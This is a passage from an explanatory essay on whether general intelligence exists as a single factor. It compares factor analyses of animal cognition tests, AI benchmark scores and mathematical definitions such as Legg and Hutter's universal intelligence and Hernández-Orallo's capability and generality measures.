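The true correlations may also be higher than the measured ones. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, argue that animal tests are unreliable, which lowers the measured correlations between them. The standard correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is roughly its correlation with a repeat of itself. If both reliabilities were 0.5, the average correlation of 0.185 would become 0.37. For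 the corrected average to reach 0.5, both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.37.

That is plausible, because the pheasants were not very consistent even across similar tasks, and Banerjee and colleagues suspected that some of their tamarin tasks had low reliability. But a correction of this kind is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. Until researchers routinely test the same animals several times on each task, they will find it hard to tell a weak general factor from a strong one measured with noisy tests.

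### The cleaner fish

Cleaner fish live on coral reefs and eat parasites off larger fish. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, caught 80 females on the Great Barrier Reef and obtained full results from 69. The first task measured how quickly a fish switched to a green plate after learning to find food behind a yellow one. The second counted how often it bumped its head against a transparent barrier before swimming around it. In the third, food was always behind whichever of two plates showed more black squares.

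The three correlations were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05. The first component still explained 38.5 per cent of the variance, which is within the range for Matzel's mice. But it would explain 33.3 per cent even if the three tests were completely uncorrelated, so the two results have little in common despite the similar percentages.

| | Number of tests | Share of the first component or factor | Share with unrelated tests |
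|---|---|---|---|
| Boys at Spearman's preparatory school | 6 | 68% | 17% |
| Mice (Matzel and colleagues) | 5 | 38–43% | 20% |
| Animals at Poirier's average correlation | 6 | 32% | 17% |
| Cleaner fish (Aellen and colleagues) | 3 | 38.5% | 33% |

In the fish, the number task also had a negative loading on the first component, so there was no general factor even in name.

Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported a general factor after all. They averaged each fish's ranks with equal weights, rather than letting the analysis choose the weights, and correlated every task with that average. All the loadings were positive, and the factor explained 29.9 per cent of the variance. When they added a fourth task, in which a fish had to eat the food it liked less to get more food, the factor explained 19.3 per cent.

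Each task is part of the average it is compared with, so it will correlate with that average even if it is unrelated to the other tasks. The average would account for 33 per cent of the variance in three unrelated tasks and 25 per cent in four. The reanalysis found less than that both times, as expected when the correlations between tasks are slightly negative. Woodley of Menie and colleagues urge caution because their factor accounted for less variance than a single task. They also found that the fish did not differ significantly from the average of 12 other species. But four unrelated tasks would have come even closer to that average than the fish did, so the comparison does not support their case.

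Their other argument, about measurement error, is better. The fish differed little from one another on the number task, and a test that barely separates individuals cannot correlate strongly with anything. Gingins, Marcadier and colleagues (2018) had earlier found, in *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task*, that this species' performance varied with the experimental set-up. With 69 fish, each correlation is also uncertain by about 0.24 in either direction, which is more than Poirier's average.

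The lack of a positive manifold in cleaner fish is evidence against some critics' view that any brain will produce one because different tasks inevitably share some neural machinery, as in Thomson's model. Aellen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the larger brains of mammals and birds contain some central capacity that many tasks draw on, while fish brains are more modular, with more separate, specialised parts. But cleaner fish can't be taken to represent fish in general. A study of 80 guppies, which Woodley of Menie and colleagues cite, found positive correlations among three learning tasks and a factor that explained 57 per cent of the variance.

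### Factors between species

The figures are far higher when researchers compare species. In 2011, Reader, Hager and Laland compared 62 primate species on social learning, tool use, innovation, deception and extracting hidden food. A single factor explained more than 65 per cent of the variance. It also correlated with the general factor that Deaner and colleagues had found across 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). Amici and colleagues report that this earlier factor explained 85 per cent of the variance, but Banerjee and colleagues report the 85 per cent as a rate of correct predictions, so it cannot safely be compared with the other figures.

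A general factor between species does not imply one within any of them. Suppose the monkeys of one species average 40 points on each of two tasks, and the apes of another average 60. Within each species, scores have a standard deviation of 5 and are uncorrelated across the two tasks, so neither species has a *g*. An analysis that pools equal numbers of monkeys and apes would still find a correlation of 0.8 between the tasks. Conversely, two species could have identical averages on every task while individuals within each species differed in an ability that affects all the tasks.

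The causes can differ as well. If living in large groups favours both social learning and innovation, species that live this way will tend to be good at both, even if the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain and evolved separately. Amici and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to the cross-species studies. They also point out that many of these studies combine results from different laboratories, where a species may do badly because of the testing methods.

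Their own study avoided much of that problem by using comparable procedures on 99 primates of seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks tested memory, self-control, following food under moving cups, and choosing which cloth or string to pull. Some species did better overall, and this general difference explained 17 per cent of the variance. A factor specific to the kind of task also explained 17 per cent, while differences between individuals played a minimal role.

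If one species beats another at task A but loses to it at task B, a general factor cannot fully explain the difference between them. Amici and colleagues write that such reversals are rather common, so in many pairs of species neither dominates the other.

### The choice of tasks

Humans choose the tasks used to test animals, and they tend to choose ones that humans find interesting. *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* describes a task taken from life on a reef instead. Each animal could eat from two sources of food, but if it started with the permanent one, the experimenter took the temporary one away. To get both, it had to start with the temporary one. Cleaner fish make choices like this all day, because a dissatisfied client fish can leave for another cleaner. Adult cleaners did better than all three primate species.

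The result is open to dispute, partly for reasons the researchers list themselves. The fish swam between compartments and took the food in their mouths, while the primates reached out and grasped it. The same arrangement would have kept the primates from seeing both rewards at once. The primates might therefore have done worse because of the procedure.

But the same excuse applies to the fish when they lose. Aellen and colleagues also gave their cleaner fish a standard test of whether an animal understands that hidden objects still exist, and the fish did no better than chance. Later, *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* reported failures in visual and spatial tests of working memory. Cleaner fish would rank above chimpanzees on a list of tasks from the reef and well below them on a list from a primate laboratory. As with the human and machine A, the ranking depends on how the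 tasks are weighted, and nobody has a neutral way to set the weights.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) point out in *The evolution of general intelligence* that natural selection may give a food-storing species an exceptional memory for places without making it any better at other things. Such a species would seem brilliant if tested only on hidden-food tasks, but a test that left them out would miss what it does best. Researchers dispute how much of an animal's mind consists of specialisations like this.

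The same task may test different things in different species. Flaim and Blaisdell note that an early study of children found no relation between IQ and learning which picture earns a reward, whereas equally simple learning is related to the general factor in mice and birds. In humans the relation appears with harder versions, such as learning three responses to each of several words. Flaim and Blaisdell suspect that experience explains the difference, since schoolchildren have seen hundreds of similar exercises and laboratory mice have seen none. They also note that test batteries for birds nearly always include self-control, which researchers have rarely related to *g* in humans. So even if a general factor explains 40 per cent of the variance in both mice and people, it need not be the same factor.

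### Whether a general factor is general intelligence

Burkart and colleagues made the most ambitious case that general intelligence exists outside humans, in an article that drew 28 published commentaries. They distinguish the statistical factor from general intelligence itself, by which they mean flexible behaviour and the ability to reason. They consider the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but think researchers still need to show that the factor measures it. When they wrote, this work had begun in rodents but mostly not in primates.

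They also thought that general intelligence was an evolutionary puzzle. General learning is slower and less reliable than a specialised instinct, and it may need a lot of brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. They favour a cultural explanation, in which a young animal that can learn from others acquires useful skills with much less trial and error, so the benefits of general learning ability outweigh these disadvantages. Skills learned in this way can later become automatic and look like instincts, so an observer who sees a specialised skill in an adult animal can't assume that the animal was born with it.

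Several commentators rejected the first step. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied that Burkart and colleagues had confused a pattern in the differences between animals with the way an animal's mind works. General intelligence, they wrote, is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) made much the same point in the title of their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also objected to ranking species by cognitive ability. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina wrote that Burkart and colleagues' article contains several non-equivalent definitions of general intelligence, so evidence for one might not support another.

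Shuker and colleagues are right that correlated test scores do not establish general intelligence. Banerjee and colleagues had already explained how a general factor could arise in a mind made entirely of specialised parts. If some individuals have nerve tissue that works better throughout the brain, all their specialised parts will work better, and their scores will correlate. Harmful mutations that affect the whole brain could have the same effect. The factor would then reflect the general condition of the animal's brain, much as a car's age predicts trouble with both the brakes and the radio. Animals may still have general intelligence, but a better test for it is whether they can solve new problems for which they have no ready-made skill.

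Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the *g* factor also does not measure how general any one animal is. A colony of identical animals that could each solve every problem in the laboratory would have no *g* factor. A colony in which each animal could do only five simple things would have a very strong one if some animals did all five better than others.

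## Evidence from the test scores of AI systems

A researcher can repeat Spearman's study on machines with only a table of scores. Each row is an AI model, in place of a schoolboy; each column is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers); and each cell is the share of questions the model got right. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the table has a positive manifold, and the usual calculation will extract a general factor from it.

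The benchmarks look about as different from one another as school subjects. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, such as working out how much money each boy in a large family gets. In HellaSwag, the AI system reads the start of a scene, such as a woman with a bucket and a dog that is avoiding a bath, and chooses the most plausible of four continuations. Other benchmarks test programming or knowledge of law and medicine.

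### What the factor analyses found

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. The three factors correspond roughly to comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word of a text, and together they explained 82 per cent of the variance.

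The three factors were positively correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51). But models with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). Combining these abilities into a single score would hide this important difference.

The sample had only 29 models, though, and they were closely related. OpenAI and Cohere had made 17 of them, and many of the 29 were different sizes of the same design. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 0.90 is the usual minimum.

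Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They took 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and compared scores on 12 tests chosen to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They found a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance and a smaller factor that mixed reading with subject knowledge, rather than the four separate factors they had planned for.

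Gignac had earlier proposed calling this positive manifold "artificial general intelligence", since human general intelligence also exists at every level of ability. By that definition, a population of very weak models could have AGI. In the study itself, Ilić and Gignac instead use the term "artificial general ability", because the models may display achievement (expertise acquired in training) rather than intelligence, which they take to involve solving novel problems. They leave open which of the two the factor represents.

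More recent studies have also found strong factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, had the largest sample, with 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Krakauer had complete scores on five benchmarks for only 19 models, but these included well-known systems from the leading companies.

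| | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (one of three) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests, but most are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of humans. Going by these figures alone, intelligence looks more like a single quantity in machines than in people.

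### Why a strong factor was to be expected

Benchmark scores can show a strong general factor even when none of the programs tested can solve problems. Suppose a set of programs can only look up stored answers. Each program stores a random selection of questions and answers, taking the same share from every benchmark, and the shares are spread evenly across the programs from 30 to 90 per cent. If each benchmark has 1,000 questions, scores on any two benchmarks will correlate at about 0.99, and a factor analysis would find a stronger general factor than any in the table.

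Real language models are not lookup programs, but Krakauer gives several similarly uninteresting reasons why their scores can rise and fall together. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so a table covering several years contains early models that score poorly across the tests and later ones that score well. Pooling them has the same effect as pooling monkeys and apes. Companies also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which could work like Thomson's dice, with each shared piece counting towards several tests. Unlike schoolboys, models are built by developers who know the tests in advance and compete to do well on them. Kearns adds that benchmark questions sometimes end up in the training data, in which case the model is partly a lookup program.

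To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With its effect removed, the share of variance explained by the first component across his five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore accounts for only part of the factor. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark still tend to do so on the others.

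Model size may also help explain why scores on different tasks correlate, since larger models usually do better and some companies can afford much larger models than others. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's parameter count, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That is close to the average correlation between human mental tests, which Ilić and Gignac put at 0.45 to 0.50.

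Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for model size that researchers have mistaken for an ability. He built an alternative statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. In this version the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance.

His own results weaken this argument. Besides using information about size, the alternative analysis assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score, in which scores flatten out near the bottom and the top. When he kept the S-shape and left out size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The S-shape therefore split the dominant factor, and the information about size made little difference. Parameter count also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original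 factor. His model also lets the factors correlate, and correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as Thurstone eventually accepted for humans.

He is more persuasive when he questions whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Two tests of mathematics should correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of history. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores give no reason to think that the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular. All the benchmarks might measure the same thing. Haznitrama and colleagues similarly complain that their ten benchmarks are largely redundant.

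None of these analyses removes the effects of shared training text or of developers aiming for the same tests, and it is hard to see how scores alone could. Removing these effects would require models trained on quite different material by developers who had never seen the tests.

### Has the general factor peaked?

Krakauer thinks the factor rose and has since begun to fall. He divided his models into four periods and extracted the first component for each. All four analyses used the same benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

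| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that every company followed the same recipe until early 2024, training bigger models on more text, so their models improved at everything together. After that, some specialised their models for programming, while others built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. A model could now be ahead in competition mathematics without being equally far ahead in general knowledge.

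This is plausible, but the last row of the table is almost no evidence for it. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.98. The first component is no more informative, because with so few models it tends to be large even when the tests are unrelated. Four unrelated tests would give a first component of about 60 per cent on average if four models took them, and about 72 per cent if three did. The figures for the last and the earliest periods are not far above these.

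The comparison between the two middle periods is better. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer regards this as a real divergence between models, since release dates vary little within a period. But seven models are still very few, and the decline may partly reflect tests that had become too easy, a possibility Krakauer himself describes. Once most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and owe more to luck and faulty questions. Correlations with other benchmarks then weaken even if the models' abilities are as closely connected as before.

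The result also depends on how the models are grouped. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, keeping the earlier ones, the first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance on the four benchmarks. The large differences between early and late models mask any recent divergence. He also never found a statistically significant second factor when he compared his results with randomly shuffled scores, though the last period had too few models for this check.

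The data also have problems. His full table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the cells are empty, mostly because companies stopped reporting old benchmarks and new ones did not exist when early models were released. He gives the filled share as 42 per cent, but his count of 246 filled cells out of 546 gives 45 per cent. He reports 28 positive correlations for six benchmarks in one place and for eight in another, but only eight benchmarks have 28 pairs. His set of six includes a correlation of 0.04, which is close to zero, between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU. For his five main benchmarks he gives an average correlation of 0.82, but a first component that explains 90 per cent of the variance with nearly equal weights requires an average of about 0.87.

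Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. He removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that gains in one ability come at the expense of others.

The negative correlations that remain after removing the first component mostly follow from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, even among models with no trade-offs. But MATH and a benchmark of graduate-level science questions stayed positively correlated, as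 did GSM8K and HumanEval, which may suggest that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills in these models.

### One number for every model

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would not work, because few models take the same set of tests and benchmarks go out of use once models master them. The index relies instead on the idea behind item response theory, a method psychologists use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model gets an ability and each test a difficulty, and the calculation estimates all of them together. Kearns gives the standard formula for the chance of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question:

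*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. The slope *α* determines how sharply success rises with ability, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. When *c* is zero, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. A model tested only on old benchmarks can therefore be placed on the same scale as one tested only on new ones, as long as results from other models link the two sets.

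Ability enters this formula only through the difference *θ* − *β*. If Epoch added 100 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores would stay the same, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, since doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. Whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero and unit by convention.

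In September 2026, Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* ranked OpenAI's model of that name first on the index with a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Under the index's method, a 17-point difference multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Ratios of these scores are no more meaningful than ratios of IQ scores, so the result does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

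### When the leader loses

On a single scale of this kind, a model with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, provided that scores rise with ability. If the lower-ranked model wins on any benchmark, that result has to count as an error or as a sign that one number is not enough to describe ability.

GPT-6 Astra leads the index but does not beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on every test. OpenAI's own comparison, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, includes Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. With both models using tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. The exam has more than 2,000 questions, so a gap of nearly eight points is too large to put down to luck in the questions, although the way each company runs its model can also affect the results.

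Reversals like this are compatible with a strong general factor among models, as they are among people. They are especially likely when two models have the same general ability. Each benchmark is then a coin toss, and one of the two models wins all of ten benchmarks only once in 512 cases. The leading models at any moment have nearly the same general ability, so a general factor can very reliably separate a 2026 model from a 2023 model but help little in choosing between the two best models of a given month.

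Even a small change to a test can change which AI system scores higher. Haznitrama and colleagues gave several models the same 200 abstract puzzles in text form, once with eight answers to choose from and once with an open answer. Grok 4 Fast got 69 per cent right with the choices and GPT-5 got 54. With open answers, GPT-5 got 60.5 per cent and Grok 4 Fast got 55.5. GPT-5's lead is small enough to be chance, but Grok 4 Fast's clear lead of 15 points had disappeared.

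Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point to a similar mismatch between two tests. A model that leads on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, does not necessarily lead on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They conclude that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence as a hidden property and instead measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks. This avoids any claim about a hidden cause, but someone still has to set the weights by deciding how often each task occurs in the range. If coffee gets half the weight, machine A loses to the human on this measure too.

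Comparing models with humans is harder still, because the format of a test can affect them differently. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models released in 2025 and compared the results with those of small groups of people. Humans solved 81 per cent of the abstract puzzles presented as pictures but about 44 per cent of those presented as text, while the models generally did better with text. Another test involved finding hidden tokens by opening boxes without wasting moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only images of the boxes, and 0.99 when the images came with a written description that added no information. People with the same record of earlier moves averaged 0.98.

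The pattern of easy and hard conditions resembled the human one for only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the other eight it was unrelated or reversed, so they tended to do relatively well where people struggled. A general factor that ranks these models therefore does not give a human a fixed place in the ranking. The best models match or outperform people on the text puzzles, but many fall behind when the same kind of puzzle is presented in pictures.

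## Definitions of intelligence that do not start from humans

Human tests, animal tests and AI benchmarks all reflect the interests of the people who wrote them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence mathematically for any agent, then asking where humans and machines would fall. Such a definition still has to combine results from many tasks, so whoever proposes it has to decide how much weight each task gets and explain why.

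### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt to define intelligence without starting from humans in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then expressed as an equation.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time. If they are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The rewards determine the goal, so the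 same framework can describe chess, an exam or a search for food.

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. The weight of each environment depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight. An agent's universal intelligence is then

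Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ*, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, which asks what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. People who write intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. The weights in the equation similarly favour agents that expect simple patterns.

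Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it has seen and done and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. That learner can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each one by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

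Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would rank. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but point out that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might outscore people. Nobody can calculate the answer, because no program can compute *K* in general. Mathematical argument can rank a few simple agents under the definition, but the definition does not provide a test that a person or a language model could take.

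### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In place of a language, Legg and Hutter use a chosen universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), which they call the reference machine. Choosing a different reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

Suppose two agents do equally well everywhere except in environments A and B. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and agent 2 earns the reverse. On the first reference machine, A has a complexity of 2 bits and B has 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On the second machine, the complexities are swapped.

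| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.228 |

Agent 1's score from these environments is more than four times agent 2's on the first machine and less than a quarter of agent 2's on the second. The agents and environments are the same in both rows.

A well-known theorem limits how much *K* can change when we switch universal machines. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching adds at most the length of that program. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore fairly stable for long strings, since an extra 100 bits hardly matters when the shortest program has a million. But *K* is an exponent in the equation for universal intelligence, so a translator of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, can change a weight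 by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. The environments with the shortest programs count most, and their *K* can also change the most in proportion to its size.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine. They suggest using only simple machines, and expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They say that nobody has found an elegant way to identify the simplest machine.

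Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, without such a restriction, a suitable choice of reference machine can put AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or the score of any computable way of behaving arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that universal intelligence, which Hutter had helped define, is "entirely subjective".

Suppose an agent does nothing but press the left button. Some computable environment gives full reward to an agent that keeps pressing left, but no further reward to one that presses right. On most machines this is one environment among a great many. But someone can build a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program and every other environment has a very long one. This environment then has nearly all the weight, so the agent that only presses left scores close to perfect, and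 an agent that starts by pressing right scores almost nothing, even if it would do very well in other environments.

The same trick can corrupt an agent's own reasoning. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs under which any departure from a fixed way of behaving probably leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI with these beliefs conforms as long as it gets a tolerable reward for doing so, and so never discovers that the beliefs are false. A system that only predicts a sequence would soon recover from bad starting beliefs because the data would keep correcting them, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it tries.

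These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call one of the machines in their proofs unnatural. The theorems therefore show that the equation alone cannot determine how intelligent an agent is until someone specifies which reference machines are sensible, but not that two sensible machines would disagree about, say, a person and a mouse. Legg and Veness had already proposed one restriction in 2013. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it, the weights must be "symmetric", which gives an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2. This fixes one point on the scale but leaves many sets of weights to choose from.

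### Whether simple environments should count for more

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but they object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Nature contains both, they write, since elementary particles make up planets and single people make up nations. They add that machine learning researchers have defended Occam's razor on practical grounds, such as reducing computation and the risk of fitting noise, which do not require the truth to be simple.

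Some preference for simplicity is mathematically unavoidable. Only a finite number of programs are shorter than any given length, so if the weights have a finite total, the share left for environments with longer programs must approach zero as that length increases. But the total would still be finite if most of the weight went to environments whose shortest programs are between one and two million bits long. The mathematics does not require each extra bit to halve the weight, so Dominitz and Manski are right that the particular weights are an assumption. Legg and Hutter could reply that the weights are part of what they mean by intelligence, rather than a forecast of which environments an agent will meet, but then someone else could define intelligence with different weights.

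### Capability and generality

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a usable test, the C-test, from similar ideas. It asks people or programs to continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and rates the difficulty of each series by a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable. In their 2021 paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that "general intelligence" mixes up how difficult the tasks an agent can solve are and how evenly it succeeds across tasks of similar difficulty. They use difficulty to measure the two separately.

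Their method begins with a graph of an agent's success rate, *ψ*, against the difficulty of the tasks, *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Generality depends on whether the successes are concentrated on the easiest tasks. Measuring this also requires *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, which gives more weight to successes on harder tasks. The spread of the curve is *S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²), and generality is 1/*S*. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite.

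They illustrate the difference with two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. By this measure the second agent is more general, even though it fails two of the six tasks completely and the first gets something right in every task. The two failed tasks were hard, and the second agent is reliable on easy questions and poor on hard ones. The first is equally patchy at every level of difficulty, and it gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

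Invented agents with the same average make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 8, with tasks spread evenly along the scale.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves 62.5% of tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 3.87 | 0.26 |
| Solves only the tasks harder than 3 | 5 | 5.48 | 0.18 |

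The last agent is an extreme specialist that solves the hardest problems but fails trivial ones. If two agents have perfect generality on the same scale, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so a single number is enough to rank them. For less general agents, capability alone does not predict which one will do better on a particular task.

The method needs only one agent, whereas a *g* factor needs a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found that no factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variance, so by Spearman's standard there was hardly any general ability. Yet some individuals were highly general in the new sense, since they solved nearly every puzzle up to their own limit of difficulty.

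Comparisons between humans and machines gave mixed results. On the letter series, two programs designed around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people, because they failed easy series that followed other patterns. In an experiment on recognising distorted pictures, humans had both the highest capability and the highest generality. But on a benchmark in which people and simple learning programs had to work out from rewards what to do, they had similar capability and the programs were more general. Across all their data, the researchers judged that humans tended to be more general, though the machines date from 2021 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about the systems of 2026.

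The results also depend on the difficulty scale. Suppose one agent solves 60 per cent of tasks at every level from 0 to 10, and another solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Their capabilities are 6 and 5. If the upper half of the scale is compressed so that the hardest tasks have a difficulty of 7 instead of 10, the first agent's capability falls to 4.2 and the second's stays at 5. The second agent now leads, even though the tasks are still in the same order of difficulty.

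The same thing happened with real data. The researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by their measurements. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. By that measure, the most capable program was a neural network. They then rated difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The programs' answers were the same, but the most capable program was now a linear discriminant, a much older statistical method, and the most general program had changed too.

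There may be no neutral scale for comparing minds that find different things hard. The tests of ten AI models on psychological puzzles showed that many systems do relatively well where people struggle and badly where people do not. Such a system would look like the erratic specialist in the table if the scale were based on human difficulty, but a human could look just as erratic on a scale based on what the machine finds hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that researchers will develop a universal measure of difficulty, perhaps based on the resources a task requires, but any such measure based on program length would bring back the problem of the reference machine.

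### LeCun, Hassabis and "general"

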